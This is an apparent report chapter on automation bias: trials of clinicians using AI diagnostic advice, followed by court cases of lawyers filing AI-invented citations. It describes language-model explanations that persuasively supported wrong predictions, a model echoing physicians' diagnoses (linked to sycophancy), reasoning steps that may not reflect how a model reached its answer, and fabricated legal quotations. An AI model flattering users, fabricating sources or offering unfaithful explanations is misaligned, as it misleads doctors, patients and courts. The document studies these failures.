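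The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. According to The Hospitalist, the first two descriptions came without AI, the next six with an AI model's predictions and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague. For 226 of the clinicians, each prediction came with a heat map on the chest X-ray showing which areas had most influenced it. The other 231 saw only the predictions.

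Jabbour and colleagues had deliberately biased some of the models. One predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and its heat map highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes another that predicted heart failure for overweight people and highlighted their body fat. The researchers expected clinicians to notice that these areas were unrelated to the disease.

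The clinicians were 73% accurate without AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives their accuracy with it:

| | Predictions alone | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The heat maps recovered only 2.2 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that patients did not have. Two thirds of them did not know that AI could be biased by patients' demographics, so they may not have realised what a heat map could reveal. Clinicians with more training in reading X-rays might have done better.

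Even a clinician who noticed the highlighted bones would have learned only that the prediction was worthless, and the diagnosis would still have taken as much work as it did without AI. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit, so an explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it reduces that effort by making the answer easier to check than the task is to solve. If an agent reports the diameter of a nodule and draws the measured line on the scan, a radiologist can check it at a glance. A paragraph about why the diameter matters would not make the check easier.

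This may be why explanations have sometimes helped specialists when they point to features the specialists already use. In 2024, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that such explanations raised dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the AI. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a 2025 study of 76 dermatologists, found that the explanations also raised balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) from 79.9% with plain AI to 82.7%. However, 20 of the dermatologists did worse with the explanations.

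An average gain like this does not show whether explanations protect people from wrong advice. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a small clinical user study of software that recognises genetic syndromes from faces, analysed right and wrong predictions separately. Wrong predictions lowered participants' scores by almost the same amount with explanations (0.205) as without them (0.213).

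### Explanations written by a language model

A language model can write a plausible explanation for almost any prediction, including a wrong one. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied how such explanations affect lay people and doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026.

In the study, 623 lay people each looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. An image classifier was right about ten of each participant's photographs and wrong about two. Some participants saw only its prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation by GPT-4V, a language model from 2023 that can analyse images. GPT-4V's task was to explain the classifier's prediction, so its text supported even wrong predictions. In one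 case, the classifier had mistaken a harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves.

The table shows how much the lay people's accuracy changed, in percentage points, from an overall 69.7% without AI:

| What they saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
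| Language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The text increased both the gain and the loss. The earlier formula for a fallible tool implies that the AI would have to be right about 63% of the time to help people who saw only its prediction, and about 61% of the time to help those who also read the text. These thresholds are close, which suggests that the text made people follow the AI more without making them much better at telling when it was wrong. The text had this effect even when dermatologists had rated it as poor.

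The 153 primary care physicians in the study had a much harder task because they had to name the disease in each photograph without a list of options. Without AI, their first answer was correct only 11.5% of the time. With the AI, which was right about roughly 79% of the images, their accuracy rose by 21.5 points. They gained the most from predictions alone (25.8 points) and the least from the language model's text (17.7), but this difference was not statistically significant (Digital Health Insights, *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?*, 2026). The text did help physicians judge their own reliability. Their confidence correlated with their accuracy at 0.49 with the text and 0.08 without AI.

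The physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong, whatever explanation they saw. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* therefore reported that wrong AI assistance did not mislead clinicians. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* also described them as resilient, but stressed that they deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. Both accounts can be right because they use different measures.

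The first account rests on average accuracy, which could not fall far below 11.5%. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would score the same. About half of the physicians gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and each saw two or three wrong predictions. If they were as accurate on those images as on the rest, wrong advice could have overturned only about 20 correct first diagnoses. The steady average is therefore weak evidence that physicians resist wrong advice.

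The second account rests on the share of "deferential" physicians, those who were right only on images that the AI also got right. Among physicians who read the language model's text, this share was 19 points higher when the AI's answer came first. With about 19 physicians for each combination of explanation and order, the difference is roughly four people. The measure is also crude, because a physician who ignored the AI entirely and stayed at 11.5% accuracy would probably miss every image the AI got wrong, and so would count as deferential. But Xu and colleagues assigned the order at random, so this flaw should have affected both groups about equally.

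Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted wrong advice when they had judged the image first, but that text shown before that judgment could still bias them. They gave the same task to 320 medical students, who deferred more than the physicians. This fits the idea that expertise protects against over-reliance, although students who know less dermatology are also more likely to be counted as deferring when they did not follow the AI.

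### Judging before seeing the advice

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think for themselves before they can accept an answer. Committing first should reduce anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information received. Other forms of cognitive forcing show the advice only on request or make the user wait for it.

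Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, introduced cognitive forcing as a remedy for over-reliance on AI. In their experiment with lay people, it reduced over-reliance significantly more than simple explanations did. But the better people performed with a design, the less they tended to like and trust it. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited most from cognitive forcing.

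*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the commitment design on specialists. Nineteen veterinary radiologists, with a median of nine years of experience, looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the AI's and could revise. The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 other radiologists had reported it. By that standard, the AI was right on 94% of findings and more accurate than the participants.

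The radiologists who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's rarely changed it. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, and only 5% of those that had differed from the AI's. Their final answers matched the AI's 89% of the time, compared with 91% for the group that saw the AI's answers at once. If both groups would have disagreed with the AI equally often without seeing its answers, seeing them at once removed about a fifth of the disagreements, and seeing them later removed about a twentieth.

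Commitment protected the radiologists from some wrong advice but also made them use less of the correct advice. The table gives their accuracy on the findings where experts were least likely to disagree about the right answer:

| When they saw the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Together with the X-ray | 96% | 62% |
| After committing to their own | 94% | 66% |

Radiologists who committed to an answer first were four percentage points more accurate than the other group when the AI was wrong and two points less accurate when it was right. At those rates, committing first improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong far less often. Their lower accuracy when the AI was right came mainly from false alarms that they did not withdraw. They reported 6% of absent findings as present, compared with 4% in the other group,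 but missed no more of the findings that were present. With so few participants, all of these differences could be due to chance.

Committing to an answer first also seems to have made the radiologists less willing to doubt themselves. When they saw something that the AI had not flagged, those who had committed wanted a colleague's opinion in 6% of cases, and the others in 11%. Those who had committed found the AI useful for 17% of the images, and the others for 36%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished analysis takes effort, and they cite research showing that people find it hard to reverse a decision. The extra step did not measurably lengthen the task, perhaps because the radiologists who took it spent little time on the AI's answers.

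However, people do not always stick to their first judgement. The clinicians in the ear study also judged first, but they accepted most of the AI's corrections, which were usually right, whereas some of the veterinary radiologists complained that their AI was often wrong. Whether committing to a judgement first leads to under-reliance may depend on how much people already trust the tool.

The evidence that committing to a judgment before seeing the AI's output reduces deference is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the order made no significant difference to the final accuracy of either lay people or physicians. A hospital might still prefer to have radiologists read first without AI for legal reasons, since mock jurors were less likely to find a breach of duty when the radiologist had done so.

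Fogliato and colleagues propose showing the AI's answers immediately but asking radiologists to give written reasons, or to consult a colleague, when they disagree with a high-confidence answer on a critical finding. This could stop them from dismissing correct advice too quickly. But it makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, so it could also encourage them to accept wrong advice.

### Withheld advice

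People cannot follow wrong advice they never see. In selective prediction, an AI system withholds its prediction when it is unsure, or when the prediction might do harm, and leaves the decision to the person. Researchers have mostly evaluated this by simulation, using decisions that people and AI had made separately. The simulations assume that people who receive no prediction decide as they would without AI.

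*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states, again using patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians had a median of five years in practice. They decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any or all of which could be present. Each clinician assessed three patients without AI and then six with it. One group of 125 saw every prediction, while the other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were likely to do harm.

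The experiment used an almost ideal form of selective prediction. The researchers knew the true diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction and only a few correct ones. About 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, so it would show some wrong predictions and probably withhold more correct ones.

The results below cover only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or was one of those few correct ones:

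| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left a condition untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated almost all of the increase in unnecessary treatment but none of the increase in missed treatment. For every 100 conditions that needed treatment, clinicians left about 11 more untreated than they had without AI. Jabbour and colleagues note that failing to treat a cause of respiratory failure may do more harm than treating one that is absent. If so, withholding predictions could be worse for patients than showing mistaken ones, even if it improves overall accuracy.

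These missed treatments resemble the omission errors of pilots whose aid gave no prompt and of radiologists whose software did not mark a cancer. When patients had one of these conditions, the clinicians left it untreated about as often after the deferral message as after a wrong prediction, which in these cases meant that the AI had rated the condition unlikely. They seemed to take the lack of a prediction to mean that nothing was wrong, even though they had ticked a box confirming that the AI might or might not have rated the condition likely and that they should make their own assessment.

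However, if clinicians simply took a missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent, they should also have given less unnecessary treatment than they did without AI. They gave about the same amount, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm or rule out this explanation. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the predictions still on the screen drew clinicians' attention away from the condition whose prediction was withheld. For example, a clinician who sees a high score for pneumonia may treat the pneumonia and think less about heart failure.

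The second explanation would matter less if the system withheld its advice on the whole case. Jabbour and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Bondi and colleagues on a wildlife conservation task. Participants saw either all of the AI's advice or none of it, and withholding it reduced the harm from wrong advice. Withholding all advice is closer to the division of labour that Agarwal and colleagues recommend for chest X-rays, where a radiologist handles some cases without seeing a prediction. But a radiologist who knows that the AI has withheld its prediction may still infer something about the case from that.

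Experience with such tools may help. When the AI withheld its predictions, the share of conditions left untreated rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used decision-support software at work, but by only two points among the 78 who had. The experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference properly, so experience with the software may not be the reason.

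## Doctors working with language models, 2023–2026

Each classifier in the earlier experiments answered one question chosen by its makers. A language model gives advice on almost any medical question, in fluent prose, and the doctor decides whether and how to ask. Fluent prose may make a weak answer sound certain, although *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it identified had directly tested whether this increases automation bias. Choosing when to ask could protect doctors if they consult the model only when they are unsure, but the answer could mislead them if it depends on how they word the question.

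In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians work through complex written cases. Those who could use a language model however they liked mostly looked up facts or confirmed what they already thought. They wrote simple prompts, scanned the reply for a single confirming cue and moved on. Others wrote a referral note to an imagined specialist, gave it to the model as a prompt and engaged more deeply with the reply. The study had too few participants to show how common these habits are.

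In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues ran an early randomised trial of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, with 50 physicians. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024) reports that physicians using the model scored 76% and those using only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources, so the physicians using it had access to better answers than they gave. In a later trial with 92 physicians, GPT-4 improved decisions about tests and treatment, but the physicians who used it spent longer on each case.

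### Flawed advice for doctors trained in AI

Unlike those two trials, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* used planted errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran the trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, and *NEJM AI* published the final version of the paper in 2026. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

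Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, which are short written descriptions of patients. For each vignette, they could consult conventional resources and, if they chose, a recommendation from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The researchers left all six recommendations unchanged for 22 of the physicians and inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six for the other 22. Three reviewers who didn't know which group each physician was in then scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

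| | All advice correct | Half of the advice flawed | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The preprint gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 points for the difference in reasoning scores. That difference is an average over six vignettes, but the groups saw different advice on only three. If they did equally well on the other three, the gap on the vignettes with flawed advice was between 23 and 28 points.

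This gap combines the gain from correct advice (*g* in the earlier formula for a fallible tool) with the loss from flawed advice (*h*), because the comparison group had correct advice on the same vignettes. Suppose physicians would score 75% alone, 88% with correct advice and 62% with flawed advice. The gap would be 26 points, but the flawed advice would have lowered their score by only 13. The trial had no unaided group, so it can't separate the gain from the loss.

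The physicians were free to ignore the advice, but the flawed advice still did damage. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If flawed advice affected only those who looked at it, the gap between the groups would be larger among physicians who consulted ChatGPT, perhaps 33 to 40 points. The damage occurred even though every physician had been trained, but the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

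### A traffic light for each recommendation

The same group, Qazi and colleagues, then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six vignettes with optional recommendations from GPT-5.1, released in 2025. Three recommendations again contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians saw the recommendations alone, and the rest also received a nudge, a change in how options are presented that leaves people free to choose any of them.

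The nudge had two parts. The top of the panel showed physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical datasets, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Beside each recommendation, they saw an accuracy rating and a coloured light. According to the trial's record on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if the usual accuracy were 85%, ratings of 90%, 80% and 70% would average 80% and produce a red light.

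Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because this figure averages results for correct and flawed advice, it does not establish that they became better at telling the two apart. They might have gained about 15 points on the vignettes with flawed advice and lost nothing on the others. Or they might have become more sceptical of all advice, gaining 20 points on the flawed vignettes and losing 5 on the correct ones, which would produce almost the same average.

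Half of the advice in the trial was wrong. If the nudge simply made doctors more sceptical of all advice, with the gains and losses just given, it would lower scores by 2.5 points on average if only one recommendation in ten were wrong. A nudge that made doctors better at telling good advice from bad would still raise scores.

The registered outcomes were the reasoning score and the accuracy of the top-choice diagnosis. Neither measures whether the nudge took extra time or how often a red light led someone to reject good advice. A hospital using the nudge would also have to run three models to rate every recommendation.

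The lights may work less well on errors that researchers did not insert. GPT-5.1 helped to rate its own recommendations, and it may detect an inserted error more easily than one it would make itself. The other two models may share some of its mistakes. A wrong recommendation with a green light could then be more persuasive than one with no light. The trial tested both parts of the nudge together, so the lights may not be responsible for the improvement.

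### When the second opinion is not independent

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) changed how doctors worked with GPT-4 rather than warning them about its advice. The researchers wrote instructions that made the model analyse each case separately from the doctor, then compare the two analyses and comment on every diagnosis. Seventy US physicians, 39 of them residents and nearly all in internal medicine, tested the system between December 2024 and January 2025.

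In one version, 27 physicians pasted the vignette into the system and saw its analysis before giving their own. In the other, 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources such as Google, then pasted the vignette and their answers into the system and could revise their answers. No third group had doctors and the model work in parallel without access to each other's answers. The model was supposed to provide an independent analysis in both versions.

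| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, after revision | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two versions could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). They may have used it more fully, as the veterinary radiologists did when they saw the AI's answers immediately. Following a model that averages 87% usually helps, so the higher score does not mean that these physicians were better at judging its advice.

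Among the physicians who answered before using the AI, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps improved in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12, usually by one point out of four. Their first answers also served as the 75% baseline, so some of their improvement might have come from a second look at the case. The study had no group that revised its answers without the AI.

Everett and colleagues noticed that the model's analysis was not independent of the physician's. They had told the model to finish its own analysis before considering the physician's answers, but those answers were already in the prompt. They compared 29 cases in which the model had received the physician's answers with 29 in which it had not, covering the same two vignettes. All three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared among the model's five in 48% of the first group and 3% of the second. For the recommended next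 steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

Agreement between a doctor and a model is reassuring only if their opinions are independent, and the doctor can't tell this from the agreement alone. In a hypothetical example, the doctor is right 70% of the time and the model 80%, and when both are wrong they give the same wrong diagnosis one time in five. If their errors are otherwise unrelated, a diagnosis on which they agree is right about 98% of the time. If the model instead repeats the doctor's diagnosis in half of all cases, that figure falls to about 80%.

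About 96% of the physicians in each group said that seeing the system's recommendations had increased their confidence in their own list of diagnoses. The trial did not test whether that confidence was justified, and the sample for the comparison was small. Still, the finding suggests a problem with the habit that Rahdari and colleagues observed. When a clinician gives a model a tentative diagnosis and scans the reply for confirmation, the model may only be repeating what the clinician suggested.

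Everett and colleagues connect the drift to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which can arise when developers train models on answers that people prefer. As a simple precaution, doctors could withhold their opinion from the model until it has answered. They could still commit to a diagnosis first, as Xu and colleagues recommend.

The physicians in this trial gained more from GPT-4 than those in the 2024 trial, who had worked on the same vignettes. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to the design of the system. But only 8% of their participants had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in 2024. Their participants were also told to paste in the whole vignette, while the earlier physicians could ask whatever they liked. Giving the model the whole vignette might by itself explain much of the gain.

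### An assistant that follows the consultation

A model's output can depend on the doctor even if the doctor never types a question. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested an assistant that listens to a consultation and updates a list of likely diagnoses as it proceeds. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, 13 family doctors from Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients in April and May 2025. The assistant used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, and a collection of clinical guidelines. The paper lists the assistant's maker, Medsys AI, among the affiliations.

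The researchers chose 40 difficult cases and randomly decided whether the assistant would be visible in each consultation. Without it, the doctors could not consult any reference material. They submitted up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, the list included the correct one in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it. The improvement in their first-choice diagnosis was smaller and could have been due to chance. Doctors who could look things up as usual might have gained less from the assistant.

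The assistant also ran in the background when the doctors could not see it. This let the researchers count how often doctors reached the assistant's wrong diagnosis without its help:

| First diagnosis matched the assistant's suggestion | Assistant hidden | Assistant visible |
|---|---|---|
| When the suggestion was wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |
| When the suggestion was right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |

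Most of the doctors' answers that matched a wrong suggestion would therefore probably have been the same had they not seen it. The adjusted difference between the two conditions was 17 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8), so even the remaining effect is uncertain.

Seeing the assistant's suggestion increased doctors' agreement with it by about 17 points whether it was right or wrong, so they don't seem to have become more selective about following it. A rough estimate of the harm from wrong suggestions assumes that every first diagnosis matching a correct suggestion was itself correct, and that doctors' other correct first diagnoses came from consultations where the assistant was wrong. On those assumptions, when the assistant was wrong, doctors were right in 14 of 47 consultations without seeing its suggestion and in six of 51 when they saw it. This suggests a loss of about 18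 points, similar to the gain when the assistant was right. With equal gains and losses, the assistant would improve first diagnoses as long as it was right more than half the time, and it was right in about 62% of consultations.

The assistant's only information was what the doctor and patient had said. A doctor who suspected one disease and asked only about that disease would give the assistant little evidence about others. This may be one reason the doctor and the assistant made the same mistake so often, even when the doctor could not see the assistant's suggestion, although some cases may simply have been misleading. Here too, agreement between them would be weaker evidence of a correct diagnosis than it appears.

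Consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant, averaging 364 seconds instead of 329. The benefit seemed largest in the hardest cases, and in the easiest quarter of cases the doctors did 7.7 points worse with the assistant. However, the researchers defined difficulty by how well doctors had done without the assistant, so chance may exaggerate this pattern, as in the CAD reanalysis.

### Three ways of presenting a diagnosis

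The earlier skin experiment found that a language model's explanations made lay people follow both right and wrong advice more. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked whether the format of the text matters for specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience diagnosed 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without a model. The others received advice that GPT-4 had generated in one of three formats:

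- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a list of five possible diagnoses, in order of likelihood, with a short justification for each
- a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, known as a chain of thought

The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without a model (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The gains from the single diagnosis (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) could easily be due to chance.

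| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's first diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists gave the same diagnosis when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists gave the same diagnosis when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges in the table reflect whether the model's explanation was correct. When the diagnosis was wrong, the radiologists were less likely to agree with the model if its explanation was right, but the diagnosis itself had a larger effect on whether they agreed.

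Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped the radiologists recognise errors. The comparison with the list supports this, but radiologists repeated a wrong diagnosis about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a single diagnosis and almost no explanation. The main advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the single diagnosis was that radiologists agreed with the model more often when it was right.

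The model was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, so some of the radiologists' gain came from better advice. Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did best. But when they kept only the cases where all three formats were equally correct or incorrect, the step-by-step group was 94% accurate and the list group 96%. The 12.2 points are therefore an unreliable measure of what the format itself contributes. The second check doesn't prove that the format is useless, though, because it leaves out many of the cases where advice could have made a difference.

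The list may have produced poor results because five named diagnoses can look like a complete set and discourage a radiologist from thinking of a sixth. Yet in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, the correct one appeared further down, and the radiologists often chose the first anyway. These were few cases, and the model did not fail on the same ones in every format, so the wrong answers on the list may also have been more tempting than those in the other formats.

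Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that the steps a language model writes may not be the ones that produced its answer, which also limits written reasoning as a safeguard. A radiologist can check whether each step fits the image and medical knowledge, but even if every step is sound, the model may have reached its diagnosis another way.

### What the trials have in common

All five trials used written or simulated cases, so no decision could harm a patient. They differed in where the wrong advice came from and what they compared it with:

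| Trial | Doctors | Model and year of release | Source of wrong advice | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed advice | 44 AI-trained physicians | GPT-4o (2024) | Planted in 3 of 6 cases | Correct advice |
| Traffic light | 72 AI-trained physicians | GPT-5.1 (2025) | Planted in 3 of 6 cases | The same advice without the nudge |
| AI first or second | 70 physicians, mostly in internal medicine | GPT-4 (2023) | The model's own errors | Physicians' answers before they used the AI |
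| Live assistant | 13 family doctors | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini (2024) | The model's own errors | No AI or reference material |
| Explanation formats | 101 radiologists | GPT-4 (2023) | The model's own errors | No AI |

In the three trials that compared doctors with and without a model, average scores were higher with the model, though not every gain was statistically convincing. None of these trials used a model released after 2024. The traffic-light trial used a newer model, GPT-5.1, but had no unaided group, so it does not show how much that model helps doctors. Following the advice of more accurate models would help more often, but their remaining errors might be harder to spot.

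These studies measure over-reliance differently, so their estimates are not comparable. The gap of 23 to 28 points in the flawed-advice trial includes the benefit the other group got from correct advice. The estimate from the live-assistant trial excludes errors that doctors would have made anyway, which makes it smaller and less certain. The radiologists' 30% is their rate of agreement with wrong advice, and some would have given the same diagnosis without seeing it.

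Most of the trials also gave doctors little control over how they asked for advice. In both trials by Qazi and colleagues, physicians could decide whether to look at a recommendation but did not write the prompt. The live assistant offered suggestions without being asked, and the radiologists saw text that the researchers had generated in advance. Everett's physicians could chat with the model, but only after pasting in a prepared case. The 2024 trial let doctors write their own questions, but it had no planted errors, so it could not test whether doctors who ask in their own words are easier or harder to mislead.

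## Lawyers, consultants and public officials

The experiments with doctors mostly used cases with a known answer, but lawyers, consultants and officials often use AI to write a document or support a judgement that nobody will mark right or wrong. The evidence about them also comes from more varied sources. For lawyers it comes mainly from court records, for consultants from one large experiment, and for officials from survey experiments and a study of a county child-abuse hotline.

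### Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers cite earlier court decisions to support their arguments, but language models can write a perfectly formatted citation to a decision that does not exist or invent a quotation from a real one. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first prominent case, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When challenged, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

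The entry on that case comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public register kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin. In October 2026, the register listed 2,184 decisions worldwide, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Vaquill counted 885 US entries involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The entries involving US lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reported that a separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026.

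These counts are not error rates, because an invented citation enters the register only if an opponent or judge notices it, the court writes about it and Charlotin learns of the decision. He also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was used. The total also depends on who is counting. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in early June 2026 Charlotin had 1,058 US cases, while the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw had labelled 889 and 797.

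Nobody knows how many filings lawyers draft with AI or what share of the bad ones courts catch. If courts have discovered 1,000 bad filings, the error rate would be 0.2% if lawyers filed a million AI-assisted documents and courts caught half of the bad ones, but 10% if lawyers filed 100,000 and courts caught a tenth. The rise in discovered cases since 2024 could mean that more lawyers use AI, that they check it less, or that judges have learned what to look for.

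*Who Checks the Citations* (2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT models on 92 legal drafting prompts and found that newer models no longer consistently invent fewer citations. GPT-5.1, from 2025, invented citations significantly more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues in which research tools sold to lawyers hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Neither study shows how many of these errors get past lawyers.

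### A brief with real cases and false quotations

*United States v. Farris* (2026), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, describes in unusual detail how such an error reached a court. John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug offences and was appealing against a sentence lengthened on the ground that he had led others. His court-appointed lawyer, who had practised for 40 years, had a staff member upload documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool from the publisher of Westlaw. CoCounsel produced a first draft, which the lawyer then worked on for six hours.

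The judges first became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the sources cited for them. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a similar increase in an earlier case, *Washington*, when the court had upheld it. In another case, *Anthony*, the brief quoted the court as finding no evidence that the defendant had directed anyone, although the defendant had conceded that he did.

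Every case cited in these passages was real, so checking that the cases existed would not have caught the errors. The lawyer needed to open each one, find the quoted words and read the decision. He admitted that he had not done this adequately. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and sent its opinion to the officials who handle lawyer discipline. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

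How long a check takes depends on the kind of mistake. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool that finds the case behind a citation, and a version for developers that checks a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. In a New York case reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), the judge wrote that a manual check would have exposed any of the invented citations instantly. Checking what real cases say takes longer. If a brief cites 20 decisions and each takes 15 minutes to check, the work takes five hours, and a lawyer who skips it keeps much of the time saved by using AI.

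Time pressure makes relying on AI more tempting. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, a government lawyer with a 30-year career testified that he had accidentally saved another document over his draft, panicked and used AI to catch up. He did not verify the quotations, and the opposing party found that several were invented. The judge noted that the lawyer's legal arguments were nevertheless valid, so someone who checked only whether the conclusion was sound would have missed the invented quotations.

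Some lawyers notice a problem and then rely on the tool to fix it. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports a Louisiana case in which a law clerk found invented quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented.

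These are commission errors, and the lawyers knew where to check, like the pilots with the false fire alert. But it is hard to tell from the records what the lawyers were thinking. Some may have trusted the tool, and others may have known they should check but run out of time. All of them were explaining themselves to a judge who could punish them, so their accounts may be unreliable. Lawyers also misquoted cases before they had AI, so some of these briefs might have contained errors without it.

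The register probably also misses most errors of omission. Hicks describes a test by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes needlessly conceded points or dropped strong arguments made in earlier filings. A lawyer would have to know the case well to notice a missing argument, because checking citations would not reveal it.

### Consultants and a misleading business case

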